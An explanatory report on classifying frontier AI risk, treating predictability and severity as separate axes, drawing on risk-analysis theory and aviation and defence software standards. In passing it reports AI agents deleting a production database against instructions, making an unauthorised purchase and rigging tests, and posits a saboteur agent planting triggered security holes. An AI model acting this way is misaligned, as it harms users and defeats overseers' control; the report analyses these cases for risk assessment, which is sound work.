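# Predictability and severity as separate axes in classifying frontier AI risk

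## Risk, severity, likelihood and what a risk class is for

Risk classification sorts products, activities or technologies into a few classes by the harm they might do, so that each class gets its own treatment. Regulators have long done this in aviation and nuclear power, and since 2024 the European Union has had a law, the AI Act, that does it for artificial intelligence. Most such schemes grade how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. This is somewhat harder for AI because developers grow a modern model from data by optimisation rather than designing it part by part, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains. They therefore have no blueprint that would show how the model will behave.

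This report covers *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. General-purpose means that one model does many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and making pictures. The models that count as frontier change over time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples when it defined the term, and newer models have long since overtaken them.

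The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI risks into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable answers, loss of human control) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Some of these harms are happening now, while others are uncertain but could be severe.

### Hazard, harm and the triplets

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm, and *harm* is the injury, loss or damage itself. Risk is distinct from both, as Kaplan and Garrick (1981) illustrate in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* with the example of an ocean. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, while crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* carries little because the ship is a safeguard. With AI, a model's skill at finding flaws in software is a hazard, and a hospital network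 going down is a harm. The risk depends on who has access to the model, what defences the hospital runs and whether anyone wants to attack it. Touzet and colleagues complain that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring capabilities. A capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, which has to be expressed in units of likelihood and harm.

Knowledge counts as a safeguard too. A driver who knows about a hole round the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know that some people had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would say that reaching in was not risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would disagree. They conclude that risk is always relative to an observer and to what that observer knows.

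Their definition makes risk the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad is it if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives a sample line describing a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01%, costs 100,000 dollars, injures two people, and causes some environmental trouble and embarrassment. A real analysis has many such lines. Sorting them from mildest to worst and adding up the probabilities, starting with the worst, produces a curve that gives, for any amount of damage, the chance of that much or more.

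Many people use something shorter. Multiply each probability by its consequence, sum over the scenarios, and the list collapses into one number, the *expected loss*:

$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

With a single scenario, the expected loss is likelihood times severity. Counting only the money, Kaplan's fire has an expected loss of 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 dollars, the same as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100 dollars. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading because a household could absorb the smaller loss every month and never recover from the fire. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, meaning the whole curve and not just its average, the expected loss.

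They found the curve insufficient because people who see one tend to ask how sure the analyst is of it. So they separated *frequency*, how often something would happen if the same course of action were repeated many times, from *probability*, a measure of confidence. Analysts rarely know the frequency, but they can give a probability distribution over its possible values and use that in the triplet instead of a single number. Suppose two analysts both expect one failure in a hundred years, but one has long records and the other has a hunch. The analyst with records would give a narrower distribution.

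Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, also objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete and that the scenarios nobody had thought of were the ones to fear. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a line, $s_{N+1}$, for everything not already listed. Its probability comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing on that line has happened yet, since anything that had would have its own entry. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching, so a few weeks with a new AI model count for much less than decades of reactor operation.

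### The chance of what, exactly?

*Likelihood* is the chance that a specified harmful event happens over a specified exposure or period. Without those details, a probability is ambiguous. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that "probability" can mean quite different things. Its example is a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. This may mean that rain fell at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case a dry day is very unlikely.

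For an AI system the event could be "this interaction causes harm" or "some interaction causes harm this year". Suppose the chance per interaction is one in ten million, which sounds negligible. Over a billion interactions the expected number of harms is

$$10^{-7} \times 10^{9} = 100$$

and, if the interactions are independent, the chance of getting through without any harm is about $e^{-100}$, or zero for practical purposes. A billion is not a large number here, either. Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, so two exchanges each would pass it within a week. A developer could truthfully call such a system very safe per interaction, and a regulator could just as truthfully call it certain to hurt people every year.

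Older industries deal with this by fixing the unit. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act. They fear "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever interpretation puts its product in a lower risk class.

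Some likelihoods are hard to measure in any unit. One example from Gasiola and colleagues is the use of an AI system to create a biological weapon, which is too rare or too far in the future for anyone to count cases. A strict frequentist, who reads probability as observed frequency, would give an event with no recorded cases a probability of zero, which rewards a company for collecting little data. A Bayesian starts from a prior belief and gets a number above zero. A regulator might then use the top of the plausible range if cautious, or the bottom if permissive. Gasiola and colleagues would have assessors report estimates under several interpretations rather than choose one.

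### What makes a harm severe

*Severity* is how bad a harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. It depends at least on how many people the harm reaches, whether anyone can undo it, and how fast it arrives. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists all three among the characteristics that contribute to a *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow it to comply with the Act.

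Reach is the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to count twice, because it raises both severity and likelihood. With more users, a single fault hurts more people and has more interactions in which to appear. Reversibility is separate from size. A company can refund a wrong charge to a million customers, but it cannot recall instructions for making a pathogen from the one person who has copied them. Speed matters because a fast harm may happen before anyone can respond or any safeguard can take effect.

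The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents do not seem to follow severity alone. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health or property. Few people would consider a breach worse than a death, but its deadline is shorter, presumably because a breach can spread far before the authorities hear of it.

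*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts different kinds of harm on one five-level scale, from negligible to catastrophic, which 272 experts applied to 24 AI risks. For physical harm, "substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" means more than that. Damage above 100 billion dollars and a global collapse of democracy also count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues concede that these thresholds may not be equally severe, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. The European Commission had the same problem when it assessed the AI Act's impact, and concluded that it could not put a monetary value on harm to fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by comparison instead, much as courts already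 do when rights conflict.

### The grid, and what follows from a class

Put severity along one side and likelihood along the other, and the result is the grid that many people picture when they hear "risk assessment". The British government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. Here is an invented example with the five severity levels of Saeri and colleagues:

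| Likelihood over a stated period | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |
| Likely | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Possible | Low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Remote | Low | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Somebody has to choose the words in the cells, and that choice is a *combination rule* that fixes how much extra severity makes up for a lower likelihood. Grids of this kind have known mathematical defects, but they are easy to make and anyone can read them.

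They also force each risk into one cell, though an expert may think several levels of harm are possible. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the expert study, avoided this by asking experts to divide 100 points among the five severity levels for each risk over 2025–2030. In the worked example on MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* page, a split of 20, 30, 30, 15 and 5 points gives an average severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of substantial harm or worse. This average reflects likelihood as well as severity, so it is not strictly a measure of severity. Risks with the same average can also differ in their chance of catastrophe. AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competitive pressure on developers to release unsafe systems both average 3.49, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. The error ranges overlap, so that gap should not be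 given too much weight. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the figures are averages of belief, not measured frequencies.

A risk class determines what people must do once a system is in it. Under the AI Act, practices in the unacceptable class are illegal, high-risk systems must meet mandatory requirements, and minimal-risk systems face none. Gasiola and colleagues argue that legislators set these classes using a *severity-first* approach, grading the harm and turning to probability only afterwards. Classifying by expected loss, which multiplies severity by probability, can put a terrible harm with a tiny probability in the lowest class. By contrast, the Act's ban on police use of real-time biometric identification in public places has exceptions for certain purposes but none for low odds of harm.

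For frontier models, a risk class has much of its effect at release, when it decides how much testing a model gets, what safeguards it needs, who has to approve it and whether it comes out at all. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the Code must go through its risk management process before they put a new model with systemic risk on the EU market or make a significant update to an old one. That normally means bringing in outside evaluators, and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A developer that can show its model to be "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one may go without outside evaluators. Koessler and colleagues describe a more general arrangement with two thresholds. An activity whose risk is above the upper threshold may not go ahead, and one whose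 risk is below the lower threshold needs no further safeguards. An activity between the two may go ahead on conditions. For example, the company might have to cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, run further tests, or notify a regulator who can veto the decision.

All of this assumes that somebody can list the scenarios and estimate roughly how likely they are. If nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do once people start using it, an analyst could treat that as ordinary uncertainty about likelihood, widen the distributions, put more weight on the catch-all line for unlisted scenarios, and keep using the grid. Or the analyst could object that a model with a long and steady failure record should not share a cell with one that nobody can predict, even if the best estimates of likelihood and severity are the same for both. The choice depends on whether likelihood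 already covers a system's unpredictability or unpredictability needs its own grade.

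## What it means for an AI system to be unpredictable

Whether an AI system is unpredictable depends on who is predicting, what they want to predict, and in how much detail. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, judge predictability by how far people can foresee an AI system's behaviour, including correct results as well as errors. *Predictability* here means how well a stated observer can say in advance what a system will do, at a stated level of detail.

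### One roulette wheel, three observers

A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one of them pays 35 to 1. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, give the expected return on a random bet as

$$\frac{36}{37} - 1 \approx -2.7\%$$

An ordinary roulette player knows nothing useful about the next spin. But the ball follows fairly simple laws of motion, and casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after it starts moving. Small and Tse counted rotations of the ball and wheel, estimated where the ball would drop, and raised the expected return to at least +18%. In 2004, three gamblers won £1.3 million at the Ritz Casino in London, apparently by using a laser scanner and mobile phones to make the same kind of prediction.

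The casino, by contrast, wants to know how much money it will have at the end of the year. If it takes 100 million separate one-pound bets on single numbers, it should expect to make about £2.7 million, with a standard deviation of about £58,000, or 2%. On a single bet, the standard deviation is more than 200 times the expected profit. So the wheel is unpredictable to the ordinary gambler, partly predictable to the one with the scanner, and very predictable to the casino's accountant.

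*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a formula for unpredictability with the observer built in. Slightly simplified, it is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p} \in \mathcal{F}_b} \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{p}, v)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_b$ is the set of forecasting methods the observer can use within a budget $b$, $v$ is what actually happens, and $S$ is a penalty for bad forecasts. $Q$ is the average penalty under the best of these methods. It can fall when the observer gets more data or a faster computer, even if the system stays the same. Sometimes $Q$ cannot reach zero. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always "70% heads", and with squared error as the penalty the average is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, whatever the budget.

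The same work describes six self-driving systems that all score 62.5% on average. One of them fails mainly on winding roads, so a simple formula with one input can forecast its failures, and passengers can avoid those roads. No simple formula captures the failures of two others, so passengers can't tell which trips to avoid.

Whether an AI system is predictable depends as much on what is being predicted as on who is predicting it. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants to be surprised by the wording, but it also wants to be sure in advance that the speech will not insult the audience. A forecast can also be good at one level of detail and bad at another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the example of an *agent*, an AI system that works through a task by taking actions such as searching the web or running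 code. The agent's task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that the whole task succeeds. But if one hidden cause decides both steps, the true chance is 50%, and if whatever helps one step ruins the other, it is zero. The 25% forecast is wrong in both cases, even though the forecast for each step is right.

### Five senses of the word

People who call an AI system unpredictable may mean any of five things.

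*Run-to-run variance* is variation in what a model does when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves an insurance claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next. Some of this variance is deliberate. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it picks one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely fragment, so the output should never vary.

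In practice, a model's output can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one prompt, run 1,000 times at that setting on a version of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, produced 80 different outputs. The main cause, according to a passage from the lab quoted in Willison (2025), is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, which slightly changes the arithmetic. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 outputs matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same kind of fix, which made SGLang run about 34% slower on average. SGLang also lets users fix the random seed, so that runs at higher temperatures repeat too.

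A model can behave the same way every time it gets the same input and still be *sensitive to small changes*, meaning that its behaviour changes a lot when an input or setting changes in a way that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a customer service agent that reliably helps people who write "I want to cancel my subscription" and fails those who write "please end my plan". Another agent might break when a database returns its columns in a different order. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described the same sensitivity in a roulette wheel, where a tiny change in the starting speed changes the result from red to black.

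Another kind of unpredictability is the *unforeseen failure*, which neither the system nor its users can predict on a particular task. Suppose two agents each get 10% of invoices wrong. The first makes mistakes only on invoices in foreign currencies, while the second can make them on any invoice. A company can send the first agent's foreign invoices to a person, but it has to check everything the second agent does. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" only in this sense, and they ask whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. *Calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success, is not enough for that. If both agents reported 90% confidence on every invoice, they would be perfectly calibrated, but their confidence scores would not show which invoices to check.

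*Surprise at a new model* concerns what the model can do or tends to do. A developer deciding whether to pay for a training run has to make forecasts about a model that does not exist yet. The developer may later find an *emergent capability*, an ability that appears in a larger or later model and nobody foresaw from earlier ones. The surprise may also be a habit, such as rigging the tests on a programming task instead of fixing the program. Once discovered, either can be completely consistent from one use of the model to the next.

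Finally, *unlisted hazards* are those nobody has thought of, so they have no scenario, probability or test. Kaplan and Garrick included a catch-all category for them in their definition of risk. Taddeo and colleagues argue that no one can account for every source of error in an AI system, and that even an error-free system may produce formally correct but unwanted results that no one could foresee at deployment. Lin and colleagues describe agents that agree with one another because similar training has given them the same mistakes. A developer that tested its agents one at a time might not have listed this hazard.

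Unlisted hazards are easy to confuse with unforeseen failures. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without permission. Unauthorised spending was a known hazard, since OpenAI had a safeguard that required the user to confirm purchases, but the safeguard unexpectedly failed.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

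Statisticians distinguish *aleatory* uncertainty, which comes from chance variation in the thing itself, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing something one could know. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) illustrates the difference with a die. A person can know exactly how a die works and still not know what it will show. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

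In 1873, by one account, an English mechanic called Jagger had assistants record every result at six roulette tables in Monte Carlo for five weeks. Each wheel turned out to have its own slight bias. Jagger still could not predict any one spin, but he knew the odds better than the casino did, and he won until the management moved the wheels around.

Lin and colleagues give the standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let $\theta$ stand for the possible explanations of how something works and $y$ for what happens next. With entropy $H$ as the measure of uncertainty,

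$$H(y) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average chance variation that remains under each explanation, and the second is how much the explanations disagree. A coin known to be fair has one bit of uncertainty, all of it aleatory. A coin that is equally likely to have two heads or two tails also has one bit, but all of it is epistemic, and a single toss removes it.

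With this distinction it is possible to say what more testing would do for each sense of unpredictability:

| Sense | Main source | What more testing does |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variance | Chance, for an observer who cannot see the seed or the server load | Measures how often each result occurs, but does not settle the next run |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Lack of knowledge | Shows which of the tested changes matter |
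| Unforeseen failures | Either | Helps a great deal if failures follow a pattern and very little if they do not |
| Surprise at a new model | Lack of knowledge | Reduces it once the model exists, for the abilities and habits that somebody tests |
| Unlisted hazards | Lack of knowledge | Helps only if a test turns up something nobody was looking for |

The distinction is less clear in practice than in the formula. Variation between runs looks like pure chance to a chatbot user, but an engineer who has the random seed and controls the server can remove it, much as the gambler with a scanner removes some of the chance from roulette. Lin and colleagues note a similar problem with agents. An unreliable tool may return a wrong reading by chance, but the agent can often reduce the uncertainty by querying the tool again.

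Researchers disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language model agents, contrasts definitions based on how much the possible explanations disagree with definitions based on how many explanations remain. If a coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, its uncertainty is as large as it can be under the first definition, because the explanations disagree completely, but close to zero under the second, because only two remain. Other researchers define epistemic uncertainty by how far a question lies from the model's training data.

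For risk classification, the most important uncertainty is what people do not know about the model. Researchers working on language models mostly study what the model itself does not know, because this affects what an agent should do. For example, an agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but look up a missing fact. A developer could still understand little about an AI system that is well informed about the world.

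### The chess engine

Strong chess programs seem both predictable and unpredictable. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, made moves that its own programmers could not have predicted. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, points out that anyone who could predict them all could play equally well by making the same moves. Yet the programmers knew that Deep Blue would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to succeed. Arbital names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a system becomes more intelligent, an observer becomes less sure of what it will do but more sure of the outcome.

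In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a weak chess player who tries to guess the moves of Kasparov and of an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess whichever move looks best, so the guesses are the same for both. This raises the question of whether the belief that Kasparov is better predicts anything, or only expresses admiration for a player whose moves the weak player can't predict.

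Arbital's answer uses an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign every legal move a probability of being Deep Blue's choice, such as 5% each if there are 20. RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move from Deep Blue probably means you have missed something and are in more trouble than you thought, while a strange move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

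This reasoning needs a known goal and a system that is good at reaching it. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the system themselves. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) stresses that language models have to acquire through training both the ability to pursue a goal and any agreement with what people want. An observer knows much less about either than IBM knew about Deep Blue. The reasoning can also fail in very simple games. Perfect play at noughts and crosses is common knowledge, so nobody can play it in a superhuman and surprising way.

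*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns Vinge's idea into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person. That person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so nobody can make such predictions.

The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a system's decisions could make those decisions themselves, and that anyone who makes the same decisions is equally smart. The second assumption is plausible only if the predictions cover every decision, so the proof rules out only complete prediction. A person might still foresee most decisions, or every decision in an easy domain. The proof also applies only to an unaided human. A tester with an exact copy of the system, the same inputs and the same random seed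 could run the copy and read off the answer without being clever, although one could reply that the copy is then doing the predicting.

Yampolskiy concedes that forecasts better than random remain possible, and he quotes critics who think more can be predicted. Michael Nielsen thinks people could use the laws of physics to rule out some futures even after a dominant AI appeared. Nick Bostrom expects that people could infer a lot about the world a superintelligence would make from the values of its creators.

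Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof. A chess engine that can only move pieces is unpredictable but harmless. His better argument is that many paths lead to any given goal and most of them are undesirable, so knowing the goal is not enough once a system can act in the world. A user may correctly predict that a coding agent will finish its job, but not what it will delete along the way. Rabanser and colleagues report that in July 2025 the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

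### The consistent saboteur

A coding agent that planted a security hole in every program it wrote would be as predictable as a system can be, because the forecast "there will be a hole" would always be right and $Q$ would be zero. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes this worst case and therefore recommends balancing predictability against the quality of results rather than maximising predictability alone. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) likewise separates predictability from reliability because a system can fail predictably.

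Hägele and colleagues have a way to measure the difference between a saboteur and a bungler. They split a model's error into *bias*, which is consistent, and *variance*, which is not:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

For programming tasks, they score each test of the code as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With a single test, an agent that always fails has an error of 1, all of it bias. An agent that passes half the time averages 0.5, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 0.25 and its error is 0.5. They call the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first agent and 50% for the second. Error-incoherence alone does not show that the first agent has the larger error.

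They found that the share rises as models reason for longer, and they expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That change would require different precautions, but it would not by itself make the failures less severe.

The saboteur is in some ways the easier problem, because anyone who knows about it can refuse to use it. But even consistent behaviour is predictable only to people who know what triggers it. If the agent plants holes only in programs for one particular customer, whoever arranged this can predict every case, while a tester who never tries that customer's name will find no holes.

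### Rare, opaque, autonomous, out of control

Unpredictability is different from low probability. A fair coin toss is hard to predict even though each side has a 50% chance. If an event has a known probability $p$, the lowest average penalty a forecaster can expect under squared error is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 for the fair coin, about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, and almost zero for a one-in-a-million event. A forecaster who says "no catastrophe today" every day will therefore have an excellent record until a catastrophe happens. Grading a system's predictability by its average forecasting score would give almost no weight to its rare disasters. Rare AI harms are hard to predict mostly because nobody knows $p$.

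*Opacity*, the difficulty of seeing how a system works, often makes the system harder to predict. Article 36, an organisation that studies weapons policy, treats opacity in autonomous weapons as a barrier to the user's understanding and therefore to predicting outcomes. But people can sometimes predict an opaque system. The passenger who avoids winding roads can forecast the car's failures without looking inside the software. People can also struggle to predict an open system, as Schuff and colleagues found with 200 participants and a very simple program that judges whether a sentence is positive by adding up scores for its words. Participants saw 20 examples and then guessed the program's answers to new sentences. Some also saw how much each word had counted, which accurately explained the program's decisions. These explanations changed how predictable the program felt but did not make the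 guesses more accurate. Adding random noise made the guesses less accurate but did not make the program feel less predictable. A user's impression is therefore poor evidence of how predictable a system is.

*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person's approval. A script that backs up files every night is autonomous but predictable. A chatbot that drafts letters for a lawyer to check has no autonomy, even though it may write something different every time. Giving a system more autonomy does make its unpredictability matter more, because nobody checks a surprising result before it takes effect.

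*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. Control and predictability can exist without each other. A casino has full control of a roulette wheel without being able to predict the result, and someone who has just thrown a stone can predict quite well where it will land but can no longer change its path. The paper also quotes the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. This seems too strong for slow and reversible actions, which a person can observe and then undo. It is much more convincing when an action is fast or permanent. For example, a person can only stop an agent from deleting a database if they know about the deletion before the command runs.

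## How safety engineers classify failures they cannot predict

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The manufacturer can estimate how often the motor will break down by running a few hundred motors until they fail. The failure rate of the dosing software, which sets the motor's speed, is harder to estimate. The US Food and Drug Administration has described pumps with *key bounce*, a fault in which the software sometimes registers one key press as two, so a nurse who types 10 may get 100. Before anyone found this fault, no record could have shown how likely it was.

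Decades before anyone built a frontier model, safety engineers had to classify equipment such as pumps even when they could not estimate the probability of failure. They worked out several ways to do so.

### Parts that wear out and code that does not

Engineers call the breakdown of a worn motor a *random* failure. Software does not wear out, and its failures are *systematic*, meaning that they come from a design mistake and happen whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that hardware parts have measured failure rates, while only a change to the design removes a systematic failure. A spare motor will usually work when the first one breaks, but a backup copy of the same software has the same fault and can fail at the same moment.

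A systematic failure still has a frequency. Someone who knew about key bounce, for example, could count how often it happened per thousand keystrokes. But no one can say how many undiscovered faults there are or what would trigger them. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a longer record of motor breakdowns does not reduce it.

### Control in place of probability

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), treats hardware and software differently. For hardware, it uses a grid with four severity categories, from negligible to catastrophic, and six probability levels. In the optional numerical version, "frequent" means a chance of at least one in ten and "improbable" means less than one in a million. Each combination of severity and probability gives a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. A catastrophic hazard is still rated Medium even when it is improbable.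 The rating can go lower only if the hazard is eliminated, and training, warning signs and protective equipment don't count as elimination.

The Department does not accept this grid as sufficient for software. It gives as its reason that the failure probability of a software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Programmers usually write software for one application, so there is no stock of identical parts with a long record. Engineers therefore use a second matrix, which keeps severity but replaces probability with how much the software controls:

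| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts, and nothing else can reliably step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with redundant safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
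| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers are a *software criticality index*, which determines how much work the engineers must do. At 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test the software in depth for safety. At 2 they may skip the code analysis, at 3 the design analysis as well, and at 4 they only run safety tests. The Department warns that the index does not measure risk. Software rated 1 needs a lot of checking, but its design may turn out to be fine.

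The programme assigns a risk level afterwards. If the team does not do the work for index 1, the programme has to record a High risk, and for index 2 a Serious one. Missing evidence thus counts against the system even if nobody has found a fault. If the team does the work and finds a defect, an optional appendix suggests counting the independent safeguards that would still stand between the defect and a catastrophe. Engineers can count safeguards on a drawing, which they cannot do with probabilities. With no safeguards left the risk is High, with one it is Serious, with two Medium and with three Low.

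An overdose can kill, so the pump's dosing software belongs in the catastrophic column. If the software alone drives the motor, its index is 1. If the manufacturer adds an independent circuit that detects an excessive rate and stops the motor in time, the software becomes semi-autonomous, but its index is still 1. The index becomes 2 only if a nurse has to confirm each command and the pump has redundant safeguards.

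The notes to the categories mention complexity, for example in describing autonomous software as including complex functions with many interfaces. But there is no separate grade for complexity or for how well anyone can predict what the code will do.

The standard is still in use. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) updated it without changing the edition letter, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cites it in a safety supplement from that May. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, describe a 2024 review that found 62 gaps and could lead to a new edition, MIL-STD-882F. Programmes must already assess hazards from artificial intelligence and autonomy under the current edition, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing.

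### Severity sets the work

In civil aviation, severity determines how rare a failure has to be. The American limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies only to "catastrophic" failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, allows "hazardous" ones at about one in ten million and "major" ones at one in 100,000. Also, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and designers have to assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is.

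Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives one explanation of the figure for catastrophes. Suppose an aircraft type has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. That makes about $10^7$ flight hours. If each aircraft has ten systems and each system has ten ways to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 such failure conditions. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each needs a rate of about

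$$\frac{1}{10^7 \times 100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a manufacturer running 1,000 test rigs day and night would need more than a century to accumulate them. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and says that the severity of a failure's possible effects should determine how rigorously the manufacturer develops the system.

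For software, engineers usually do this by following DO-178C, guidelines that the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) dates to December 2011. The guidelines define five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition, Level B is for hazardous conditions, and the scale continues down to Level E, where failure has no effect on safety. Each level has a list of objectives, such as reviewing the design or tracing every requirement to code and tests. In the previous edition, DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 objectives for Level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D.

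The DO-178C guidelines deliberately leave out failure probabilities because current methods of predicting software reliability "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Holloway 2015, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*). The 1992 edition let manufacturers propose such methods to the regulator, but DO-178C dropped that permission. Holloway, who works at NASA, thinks one could reasonably infer from this change that the methods had become less accepted.

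Rushby calls the result a conundrum. The tolerable failure rate for Level A is 100 times lower than for Level B, but by his count Level A has only one more objective, although more of its objectives need independent checking. All the objectives concern correctness, so it is unclear why meeting more of them should make failures rarer. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest that the link is indirect, with careful development giving people confidence that faults are rare, from which they infer that failures are unlikely.

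The link can be written as a formula. Call software *perfect* if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so

$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Nuclear regulators assume that protection software is imperfect, which makes the first factor, the probability of imperfection, 1. They typically require enough random testing to show that the second factor, the probability that imperfect software fails, is below one in 1,000. If they accepted that careful development leaves only a one-in-ten chance of imperfection, testing to one in 100 would give the same result at much lower cost. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so their estimate of the probability of failure depends only on the first factor.

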